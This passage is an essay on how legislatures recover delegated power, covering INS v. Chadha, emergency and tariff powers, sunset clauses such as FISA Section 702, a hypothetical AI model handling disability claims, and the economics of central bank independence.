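If Congress gave the president such a power and later regretted it, it could pass a law to take the power back. But the president could veto that law, and he would usually want to. For about fifty years, Congress tried to avoid this problem by attaching legislative vetoes to many of the powers it granted. These clauses let one or both houses cancel an executive act without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto but left in place the power it had been attached to.

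### How the legislative veto worked

In 1929 President Herbert Hoover asked Congress for authority to reorganise the government, and suggested that Congress could review his changes. Congress granted the authority in 1932, subject to its review. Over the years, presidents submitted 115 reorganisation plans, and Congress rejected 23. During the Second World War, Congress added legislative vetoes to more than thirty statutes that gave the executive new powers. Franklin Roosevelt accepted the vetoes in exchange for those powers, although he privately thought at least one of the vetoes was unconstitutional. By 1975 Congress had put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes.

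The clause in Chadha concerned deportation. Until 1940, a foreigner in the country unlawfully could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a statute for one person. Members hated the work, and one complained that the House had spent more than five hours on four such bills without finishing any of them. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend a deportation unless both houses objected. In 1948 it required both houses to approve every suspension, but thousands of cases a year made this unworkable. From 1952, a suspension became permanent unless either house voted against it before the end of its next session.

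Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had overstayed his student visa. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and suspended it. Eighteen months later, a week before the deadline, the chairman of a House subcommittee introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and found that these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, and the House passed it without a debate or a recorded vote, so Chadha again faced deportation.

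### Both houses and the president

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, concluded that the House's resolution was legislative in substance. It changed the legal position of people outside Congress, because Chadha lost his right to stay and the attorney general had to deport him. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done this only by statute, if at all.

Under the Constitution, both houses must pass legislation (bicameralism), and it must go to the president to sign or veto (presentment). The resolution against Chadha had passed only one house and had never gone to the president. The Constitution explicitly names the few cases in which one house may act alone, such as when the Senate tries an impeachment. Burger accepted that the legislative veto was convenient, but answered that the framers had ranked other values above efficiency and that Congress had to abide by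 its delegation until it changed the law.

This reasoning also ruled out vetoes by both houses together, since they bypassed the president too. Justice Lewis Powell was reluctant to condemn the legislative veto, because Congress had put it into hundreds of statutes. He would have decided only that the House had acted like a court, ruling on one man's rights without giving him a lawyer or a hearing.

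The Court also had to decide whether the attorney general's power should fall with the veto that limited it. This question, called severability, depends on whether a court can remove the invalid part of a law and leave one that Congress would still have wanted. The immigration act said that if any provision was invalid, the rest should stand. Congress's lawyers argued that the power and the veto belonged together, but Burger found too little evidence that Congress would have gone back to private bills rather than grant the power without a veto, so the attorney general kept it.

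Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist also disagreed with the majority about severability. White pointed out that Congress had insisted on a say in individual cases for forty years and had often rejected bills that would have left the final decision to the executive. Their position would have hurt Chadha, because nobody would have had authority to suspend his deportation. But the executive would have had to ask Congress for a new grant of power, whereas under the majority's ruling Congress had to act to recover its control. This may be the most damaging part of the decision for anyone worried about recovering power.

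### White's dissent

White thought the ruling sounded "the death knell" for nearly 200 other statutory provisions. He expected that Congress would now have to either write impossibly detailed laws or abdicate its lawmaking function to the executive and the agencies.

White's best argument started from powers the Court had already approved. Agencies make rules that bind the public without a vote in either house of Congress, and the Court allows this because Congress properly passed the statute that authorised the rules. White pointed out that a statute passed in the same way had authorised the legislative veto, so he could not see why stopping a rule should require a more demanding procedure than making one. The Court had even upheld a law under which some restrictions on farm products took effect only if enough of the affected farmers voted for them, so the ruling apparently denied Congress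 a kind of veto that it could give to farmers.

Burger replied that an agency cannot go beyond its statute, and that courts can step in if it tries. White answered that this safeguard did not exist in cases like Chadha's. A person whom the attorney general has allowed to stay has no reason to appeal, and nobody else has the right to. The majority had admitted this in a footnote.

White also argued that the clause satisfied the purpose of bicameralism and presentment. The law made Chadha deportable, and his status could change permanently only if the attorney general, the House and the Senate all accepted the change. Each had the same say as under a private bill. Burger objected that this treated silence as consent, since neither house had to vote for a suspension. White answered that the Court had taken congressional silence as approval in a tax case earlier that term.

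This second argument works well for a decision that must wait for Congress before it becomes final. It is weaker for an emergency declaration. The declaration takes effect at once, so cancelling it changes the law in force without the president's agreement. The comparison with agency rules covers both situations and is harder to rebut. Burger probably has the better reading of the Constitution's text, but White was more realistic about what Congress would lose.

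He also examined the substitutes. Congress can make an agency report a decision and wait before it takes effect, which gives members time to pass a law blocking it. But the president can veto that law, so Congress would be delegating "without the certain ability of being able to check its exercise". A law passed after the decision takes effect may come too late, for example if the government has already sold weapons to another country.

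### The arithmetic of recovery

The table shows the votes needed if all 435 House members and 100 senators attend. It leaves out the Senate rule that usually requires 60 votes to end debate, which can block a grant of power as well as a repeal.

| Action | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a power | 218 | 51 | Must sign |
| Cancel a use of it by one-house veto | 218, or no vote | 51, or no vote | Has no say |
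| Cancel a use of it by two-house veto | 218 | 51 | Has no say |
| Take the power back over the president's veto | 290 | 67 | Opposed |

Without a legislative veto, a president with the support of 34 senators can keep a power that the other 66 senators and the entire House want back. The support of 146 representatives would also be enough, even if no senators agreed. This makes a power easier to grant than to take back, which is the retrieval problem.

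The two houses and the president may need to agree only briefly to grant a power, perhaps during a crisis. Later majorities in Congress inherit the grant whether or not they would have voted for it. They can take the power back fairly easily only if the president agrees, which is most likely when he disliked how his predecessor used it and does not want it himself.

### The National Emergencies Act

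Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control emergency powers that presidents had been able to keep for decades. Under the act, the president declares an emergency himself, which gives him access to special powers in other statutes. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it by giving notice. Congress originally kept the right to end it by concurrent resolution, which passes by majority vote in both houses and does not go to the president.

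Chadha left the clause in the National Emergencies Act that let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution with little chance of surviving in court. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, so a president who declares an emergency can now veto the decision to end it, as with any bill. If South Korea had had this rule in December 2024, President Yoon could have vetoed the National Assembly's vote to lift martial law.

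The change decided the outcome in 2019, when Congress tried to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He had declared it after Congress refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. The House passed the resolution to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, which would have been enough under the original act. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

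Emergencies can therefore last more than four decades. Chief Justice Roberts noted in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling that dozens remained in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. Many probably continue because few members of Congress object to sanctions on a hostile government, so their number does not prove that Congress tried to end them and failed. But if Congress did object, Roberts wrote, it would need a veto-proof majority to restrain the president.

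### Gorsuch's objection and the answers to it

The difficulty of taking back delegated power came up in November 2025, when the Supreme Court heard argument over whether the 1977 act authorised Trump's tariffs. The government's lawyer tried to reassure the justices that Congress could amend the act if it disliked how the president used it. Justice Gorsuch replied that Congress could delegate power by a bare majority but would need a supermajority to take it back. He called this a "one-way ratchet" that gradually moved power from the people's elected representatives to the executive. Justice Barrett raised the same concern.

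*Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich, 2026) cites the law professor Vikram Amar, who wrote in 1996 that the president both receives the power and takes part in deciding whether Congress may have it back. Few private agents have that second role. The shopkeeper's nephew could make himself indispensable, but the shopkeeper did not need his signature to revoke the power of attorney.

Others think Congress is less helpless. The law professor Josh Blackman has played down the problem, and Burger had already written in Chadha that the Constitution gives Congress "abundant means" of controlling the agencies it creates, including time limits and reporting requirements. A report lets members see how an official is using a power, but they still need a law to stop him. A time limit is much stronger, but Congress has to include it when it grants the power, because adding one later takes a new statute,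 which the president can veto.

Congress's control of spending is probably its best remaining tool. A president can veto a spending bill, but his veto cannot get him more money than Congress has voted. Congress can therefore cut off a programme that needs new funds every year, and a simple majority in one house may be enough to do it. Diedrich points out that this works poorly against powers that raise money, such as tariffs, or against agencies that charge fees. An emergency can also let a president redirect money that Congress has already voted, as Trump did when he used military construction funds for the border wall.

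Congress can also attach a repeal to a bill that the president badly wants. With these tools, it can sometimes recover a power without two-thirds of each house, so Gorsuch's ratchet can occasionally turn back. But using them usually requires a majority willing to risk a shutdown or to give the president something else he wants, and Congress did not have to do either to grant the power.

### Which powers are hardest to recover

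Diedrich argues that the retrieval problem is much worse for some grants than others, and worst when Congress gives the president a power with no end date or other means of recovery, as in the 1977 act. He puts grants to cabinet members in the same group. The president can dismiss these officials, so he controls how they use their powers and has the same reason to veto a repeal.

Congress can take back power somewhat more easily from independent agencies. Their heads have traditionally served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or a similar cause. So a new president may have less reason to protect an agency still run by his predecessor's appointees. Diedrich expected the Supreme Court to let presidents dismiss most of these officials at will, which would largely remove the difference.

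Diedrich also puts in this middle group powers that depend on annual funding and powers whose use ends automatically after a set time, such as the president's power to impose an import surcharge for up to 150 days. Legislative vetoes would belong here too if they were still lawful. They did not repeal a grant of power, but for his purposes Diedrich sees no real difference between recovering a power and being able to stop every use of it.

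Congress has since enacted a weaker substitute for the legislative veto of agency rules. The Congressional Review Act lets it reject a new rule by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution and is likely to do so when his own administration made the rule. In practice, the act is mainly useful against rules issued late in the previous president's term.

Diedrich finds that Congress does not have this problem taking back power from recipients without a veto, such as the Congressional Budget Office (which works for Congress), the courts, the states and private parties. But he acknowledges that the president must still sign any repeal, or Congress must override him, whoever holds the power. Congress therefore needs the same votes in every case, and the ranking measures only how much the president has to lose. A president who likes what the courts have done with a power may resist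 its repeal as firmly as he would the repeal of one of his own.

Diedrich suggests that judges in nondelegation cases should consider how hard it would be for Congress to take the power back, along with how clear the grant is and what procedural safeguards it has. This would fill a gap in the intelligible principle test, because a statute can give excellent guidance and still be almost impossible to repeal. But judges would have to predict how future presidents will behave, and they may be no better at that than they have been at judging how much guidance is enough.

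### How the House stopped the clock

The National Emergencies Act still gives members who want to end an emergency one protection against majority leaders who want to avoid a vote. Once a member introduces a resolution to end the emergency, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the full house must then vote within three days.

In March 2025 the House prevented the 15-day deadline from expiring. House Resolution 211 declared that, for the rest of that year's session, no day would count as a day for resolutions ending the emergency declared on 1 February, which Trump was using to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

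The House did the same in September for another tariff emergency, which Trump had declared on 30 July. According to Reason's *House Republicans Just Voted To Give Even More Tariff Power Away* (2025), the measure stopped the clock until 31 March 2026 and passed by 213 votes to 211, with three Republicans against. It was part of a wider procedural resolution, so members could vote for it without voting directly on the tariffs.

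The House rule took away the power of members outside the leadership to force a debate, but House leaders could still have scheduled one, and the House could have undone the rule by another majority vote. Reason therefore went too far in concluding that Congress could now interfere with the tariffs only by amending the 1977 act.

The block on the February emergency ended with the session in January 2026. In February the House narrowly rejected a new block, and on 11 February it voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. That was short of the 287 votes, out of 430 cast, that it would have needed to override a veto. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs nine days later.

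The 213 votes in September were enough to keep the House from being forced to consider a repeal, though the same number could not have passed one over the president's veto. If a safeguard is only a rule of procedure, a majority that prefers not to use it can suspend it. The Reichstag did something similar in 1933, when it changed its attendance rules before voting on the Enabling Act. A deadline would be harder to avoid if missing it ended the emergency automatically, because a majority that wanted the emergency to continue would then have to vote to extend it.

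### A recipient without a veto

An AI system has no veto either, so by Diedrich's reasoning, a power that Congress gave to one would seem to be among the easiest to recover. However, his essay does not discuss AI, and an AI system would need people to run it.

Suppose Congress let the agency in the earlier example leave its disability claims to the AI model, and five years later wanted to return them to officials. The president could veto the change, and if the agency answered to him, he might want to, because the model saved money or because it let his appointees adjust thousands of decisions by changing a few instructions. Congress would then need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him, just as it would for tariffs. If a company ran the model under contract, it would have a strong interest in persuading the president or 34 senators to protect its business.

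Even if the president was willing to sign a repeal, Congress might no longer want the power back. A repeal could end the contract on a given date, but the agency would need time to hire and train several thousand assessors to replace the model. Claimants would have to wait in the meantime, and members of Congress would hear their complaints. A majority could sensibly decide to keep the model, and the case for doing so would get stronger each year as more of the old staff retired.

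Congress had already gone through a human version of this with deportations. It once decided every case by private bill, then let the attorney general take over most of the work. By 1949 a House committee complained that even approving his decisions would interfere with lawmaking. In 1983 Burger had to judge whether Congress would have taken the work back rather than leave it to the attorney general without a veto, and he found too little evidence that it would. White disagreed, but by then Congress had let the attorney general decide the cases first for more than forty years.

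## Sunset clauses: power that lapses unless renewed

Congress can avoid much of the retrieval problem with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a temporary law ends if nobody acts, while a permanent one continues.

Sunset clauses matter because blocking a bill in Congress is far easier than passing one. To end a permanent power that the president wants to keep, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If the power has a sunset clause, 218 representatives can end it by voting against renewal, or 41 senators can do so by refusing to end debate, and the president has no bill to veto.

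When the first Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire, the supporters of an end date won. Some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal, which is close to the objection Justice Gorsuch raised in 2025.

The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton expected this limit to improve debate. He argued in Federalist 26 that members would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote "in the face of their constituents". Gersen finds it plausible but far from certain that deadlines improve debate, because members may pass a temporary law more readily in the first place, or pay less attention when they renew it.

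A sunset clause does little if the recipient can renew the power alone, as a president can under the National Emergencies Act and as Hitler did in 1943. A drafter must also choose whether to set an end date for the statute or for each use of it. The recipient should lose the power altogether when the statute expires, but keeps it for the next crisis when only a use expires. Events in 2026 tested both kinds of clause, and neither worked quite as its wording suggested.

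### The 150-day tariff

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president add a surcharge of up to 15% to import duties to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. The surcharge ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it by statute, but Section 122 itself has no end date. No president used this power for 52 years, according to *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs* (Glick, 2026).

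President Trump turned to it on 20 February 2026, hours after the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs. A 10% surcharge on most imports began four days later. He said he would raise it to 15%, but never changed the official order. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the surcharge as a likely "five-month bridge" to tariffs under other laws (Everett, 2026, *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling*).

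Senate Democrats promised to block any extension, which they believed would need 60 votes. A Republican senator suggested writing higher tariffs into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Congress neither passed an extension nor put higher tariffs in a budget bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild the tariff wall* had predicted this, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the midterm elections were approaching.

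On 7 May, before the surcharge expired, the Court of International Trade ruled two to one that it was unlawful, because the trade deficits the government cited were not the balance-of-payments deficits Congress had meant. But the court limited its ruling to the three plaintiffs, and an appeals court suspended that ruling in June, Anadolu Agency (2026) reports. For nearly all importers, the surcharge therefore lasted its full 150 days and ended at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July. Ending it on that date required no lawsuit, which is a real advantage over limits that depend on litigation.

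New tariffs began at the same minute under Section 301 of the same act, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. On 12 March, less than three weeks into the surcharge, the US trade representative had opened investigations into whether 60 economies did enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. He decided on 2 June that they did not, and on 23 July he announced duties generally between 10% and 12.5%, according to Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026). The 60 economies supply over 99% of American imports. Section 301 sets no maximum rate, and its tariffs last four years and can be renewed.

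Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) describes the change as an extension, and it must have felt like one to many importers. One legal instrument had lapsed on its end date, but the policy continued under another with a much longer term and no cap.

The deadline still had some effect, because Section 301 requires the government to investigate, collect comments and hold hearings before it sets a tariff, so it cannot easily repeat the sudden increases of 2025. Sarah Bianchi, a former trade official, told the Associated Press that there would be "less uncertainty but not no uncertainty". She also thought the investigations looked like a pretext for tariffs on the whole world, and expected court challenges.

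To limit tariff policy as a whole to 150 days, a legislature would have to apply the limit to tariffs under any statute. Otherwise, the executive can use that time to prepare replacement tariffs under another statute, as Bessent had publicly said the administration would.

### Surveillance powers and their renewals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set some of the new powers to expire. Congress extended them by three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006, after what Gersen calls a particularly intense debate. In 2015, another deadline helped opponents end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress let the remaining temporary provisions lapse in March 2020.

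Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and likewise renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without individual warrants. The agencies have nearly 350,000 targets a year, some of whom write to Americans, so the agencies collect those messages too. Members of both parties have long sought, without success, to make officials get a warrant before searching the collected messages for an American's information.

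The 2024 renewal ran out in April 2026, and Congress then voted repeatedly on what to do.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with some changes | House rejected it |
| 17 April | 18 months, unchanged | House blocked it |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Both houses passed it by voice vote |
| 29 April | Three years, with limited changes | House passed it, 235 to 191 |
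| 30 April | Second short extension, to June | House passed it, 261 to 111, after the Senate |
| 5 June | The House's three-year bill | Senate refused to take it up, 47 to 52 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | House did not pass it |

President Trump wanted the 18-month version, but 20 Republicans helped to block it (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). The three-year bill did not require a warrant to search for Americans' information, but it offered sceptics a few concessions. Government lawyers would have had to approve these searches, each search would have needed a written justification, and misuse could have led to five years in prison (KIOS, 2026, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*).

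Some obstacles had little to do with surveillance. The House speaker attached a ban on a government digital currency to win over Republican rebels, although the Senate's Republican leader had said he would not accept the ban. Before the final House vote, CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that anger over Bill Pulte, whose appointment as acting intelligence director was in dispute, could sink the extension. Hamilton's regular debate took place, but members also used the deadline to bargain over other issues.

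Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. Each year a special court approves certifications that define what the agencies may collect, and the law lets collection continue until they expire. The court had approved the latest ones in March, so the agencies could continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, because communications companies might refuse to cooperate.

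Section 122 remained in force after each use of it ended on time, whereas Section 702 itself expired and uses of it continued for another nine months. Section 702's expiry was still a serious setback for the government, which had to ask Congress for a new law instead of relying on a veto to protect the old one.

The dispute then moved to how Congress should vote. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports. They feared that members would have to accept warrantless searches to fund defence. The question was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Attaching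 a renewal to a must-pass bill largely removes the advantage that a sunset clause gives opponents.

A renewal vote is informed only if legislators can find out how the recipient has used the power. In 2026 the FBI's director said that over 99% of its searches complied with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, argues that this figure misled Congress. It cites press reports that a secret court ruling criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search. If those reports are right, the audits behind the figure could not have covered those searches.

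### State reviews and routine renewal

Critics of sunset clauses usually complain that legislatures renew almost everything. In 1976, Colorado passed one of the first laws that would close agencies automatically unless legislators voted to keep them, and about half of US states followed. Reviewing agencies took a lot of time, and the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. By the 1990s, several states had dropped their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits.

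*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a recent Archbridge Institute paper by the economist Ryan Quandt, is much more favourable. It summarises his research with Tanner Jones on about 60 years of state data. Adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27% in GDP per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. An effect that large from reviewing agencies is hard to believe. Quandt says that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he and Jones exclude states without a good comparison, and that some groups of states show negative effects. The study is better evidence that the gains came early, probably because the first reviews removed the weakest programmes and agencies then learned how to survive.

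*Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) explains why later reviews may achieve so little. People come to rely on a temporary programme, and each extension makes the next one easier. Eyal-Cohen describes a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew in size and scope until it was very hard to repeal.

Quandt would require a real vote for every renewal and forbid automatic extensions. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker would go further and put an end date on important powers that Congress delegates to agencies, so that Congress has to update old statutes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*. Section 702 shows that renewal is not always a formality, but it had well-organised opponents in both parties, and most state agencies presumably did not.

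What happens after a lapse may explain part of the difference. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it. The members who blocked renewal of Section 702 could accept a lapse fairly easily because the agencies had months of court approval left.

### Lobbying and hasty laws

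*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) objects that sunset clauses help politicians extract favours from interest groups. A company has little reason to keep paying lobbyists once its tax break is permanent, but it has to lobby again each time a temporary one is about to expire. Fewer than two dozen American tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, whereas a congressional list from 2010 contains 251. Many have end dates mainly because a temporary law looks cheaper in the budget.

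When Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law lapse after 19 years, James Madison replied that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability. Gersen answers that a lobby should pay less for a benefit that may soon end, but he admits that legislators might earn more in total from several short-term deals than from one long-term deal.

Another objection is that an end date helps bad laws pass. Frank Fagan argues in *Law and the Limits of Government* that legislatures make laws temporary partly to reduce opposition. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the idea on 1,639 American adults. Each read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance, written with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Some versions had no end date, some had an ordinary one, and others would expire or continue depending on an evaluation of the results.

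In the experiment, end dates did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The experiment tested ordinary citizens on health policy, so it cannot show how legislators behave in a crisis. It suggests that an end date can reduce some opponents' resistance without guaranteeing them anything later.

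A law may have lasting effects even after it expires. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary laws to nudge people towards better choices. If such a law changes people's habits before it ends, its expiry will not restore the earlier situation. That is welcome when the new habit is healthy, but less welcome when officials have got used to a power they were supposed to give back.

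Despite these disagreements, Gersen and Kysar hold similar views on new and uncertain problems. Gersen wants temporary laws to be the normal response to newly recognised risks. Kysar prefers laws without end dates in most areas, but thinks her objections to temporary laws are weaker for emergencies and experiments.

### When nobody can resume the work

If no new tariffs had followed the surcharge, customs officers could have just stopped collecting it. The disability agency would find it harder to stop using its AI model if its authority to use it expired after ten years and the last experienced assessors had retired by then.

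A member of Congress who voted against renewal would then be voting to stop new benefit payments. Opponents of the model would not have the leverage that opponents of Section 702 had in 2026. The model's vendor would have plenty of leverage to demand a higher price or looser supervision.

A shorter term would help. Gersen expects people to treat a law that expires in ten years as permanent until the date gets close, and an agency that did so would have no reason to replace assessors as they left. With a two-year term, the agency would have to take expiry seriously. But it would also have to pay people to stay in practice at work the model was already doing, and a budget committee might well consider that wasteful.

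Congress could also let the model run for a year after its authority expired, while the agency hired and trained assessors. The surveillance certifications provide this kind of transition, but the agencies used the extra months to keep collecting while the government pressed for renewal. A gradual expiry might work better, with a tenth of all claims going back to human assessors each month unless Congress voted otherwise. Members could then see how well the assessors coped before the model stopped completely. The handover would have to begin while the agency still employed people who could train new assessors.

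## Central bank independence: delegation that can be defended

A government that hands interest rates to an independent central bank deliberately makes that power harder to take back, whereas sunset clauses and legislative vetoes make a power easier to take back. The government does this because it expects to be tempted to misuse the power. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court left the Federal Reserve's independence in place, the same day it ended similar protection for most other agencies.

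### Why a government ties its own hands

A central bank influences the cost of borrowing. Cheaper credit tends to raise output and employment before it raises prices, so a government facing an election may enjoy the benefit and leave the inflation to its successor.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Chief Justice Roberts writes that Congress realised "it would have to tie its own hands". It gave the power to create money to the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the next national bank too, so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

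The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. Once people live on the plain, the government will want to protect them. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build houses anyway. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when announced stops being best once others have acted.

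### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott applied this idea to inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). A common version of the model begins with the government's loss, which measures how far the economy is from what the government wants:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − ȳ − k)²]

Here π is inflation, y is output and ȳ is the normal level of output. The government wants no inflation, but it also wants output to be k points above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep normal output too low. λ is the weight the government gives to output relative to inflation.

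Output depends on whether inflation surprises people:

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

Workers and firms agree wages in advance, expecting inflation of πᵉ. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and produce more. The parameter a measures how strongly output responds to this unexpected inflation.

The government chooses inflation after wages are fixed, so it treats πᵉ as given. Putting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives its best choice:

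π + aλ[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But workers and firms know what the government wants, so they expect the inflation it will actually choose. With πᵉ equal to π, the bracket shrinks to −k, and the result is:

π = aλk and y = ȳ

The government gets inflation but no extra output. With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, it would choose 1.33% inflation if people expected none, and would gain 1.33 points of output. People who foresee this expect 1.33%, but then the government's best choice is 1.78%. If they expect 1.78%, it chooses 1.93%, and so on up to 2%. At 2%, the government would lose as much from slightly more inflation as it would gain from the extra output, so it stops.

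The government's loss at 2% inflation is 6. If it could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, output would be the same and the loss would be only 4. Breaking that promise once would reduce the loss to 2.67, so nobody believes the promise without something to back it up. Even a competent, honest government can face this problem, since the loss function could describe exactly what voters want.

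### A more cautious banker

As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed that the government appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does, and then not interfere with his decisions. If he gave output a weight of 0.1 instead of the public's 0.5, he would choose inflation of 0.4%. The loss, measured by the public's preferences, would fall from 6 to 4.08.

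The drawback of appointing a cautious banker is that he does less to protect output when the economy suffers a shock. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3 points if inflation stayed at the level people expected. A banker who shared the public's preferences would let inflation rise 1 point above that level, so that output fell by only 2 points. The cautious banker would allow about 0.3 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7 points. Rogoff concluded that the best banker is more averse to inflation than the public but still gives output some weight. A fixed rule, such as a gold standard, would leave the banker even less room to respond.

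Alan Blinder, vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the 1990s, doubted that the model described real central bankers. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he argued that they could stop aiming for output above normal. This is consistent with the formula, in which the bias disappears when k is zero. If he is right, a central banker's instructions would matter more than his temperament.

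Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may also break its promise to leave the central banker alone. In that case, delegation only moves the time inconsistency from interest rates to the law that protects the bank. Delegation still helps if breaking that law is slower or more embarrassing than cutting interest rates, but how much depends on the country's courts and politics, which the model leaves out.

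### The evidence on inflation

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Alesina and Summers found no clear link between independence and growth or unemployment. As the model predicts, countries seemed to get low inflation without losing output.

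Sixteen countries is a small sample, and central bank independence was not randomly assigned among them. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that low inflation and independence have a common cause, which is opposition to inflation from banks and other lenders. Where these lenders have political influence, they can obtain both. Once he controlled for the strength of this opposition, independence no longer helped to explain inflation. Public opinion could have a similar effect, since Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 would probably have been cautious about inflation even without a statute.

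Posen also tested the mechanism. If people trust an independent bank, they should expect less inflation as soon as it promises to lower it, and the bank should then need less unemployment to keep that promise. In *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998), he found no sign that independent banks reduced inflation with less unemployment than other banks. This is some evidence against the model, although independence could still lower inflation by letting a bank tolerate a recession that ministers would not.

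Later studies covered many more countries and legal changes. Davide Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) covers 155 countries over a century and records 370 reforms of central bank law. Reform slowed after the 2008 financial crisis but picked up again from 2016. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez examined 118 developing countries in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. The link was stronger in more democratic countries, perhaps because governments there find it harder to ignore the law.

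Turkey shows that a law granting independence may mean little in practice. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last two days after the bank raised interest rates. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but few other countries had inflation nearly as high.

Even the Fed has yielded to political pressure. For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel collected records of meetings between presidents and Fed officials, and used Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chairman before the 1972 election to identify the effects of such pressure. He estimates that it raised prices persistently without raising output. This is close to what Barro and Gordon would expect, and differences in national culture cannot explain it because the evidence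 comes from one country. Overall, freedom from political pressure seems to lower inflation, but it is much less certain how much of that freedom comes from statute.

### Who sets the goal

A government can let a central bank set interest rates while still choosing the goal those rates serve. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, 1994) distinguishes instrument independence, where the bank decides how to reach a goal that someone else has set, from goal independence, where the bank also chooses the goal.

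New Zealand's 1989 central bank law required the finance minister and the bank's governor to agree on a public inflation target, initially 0 to 2%. The governor then chose how to meet it and could lose his job for failing. The government could override the goal for up to a year at a time, but had to do so openly.

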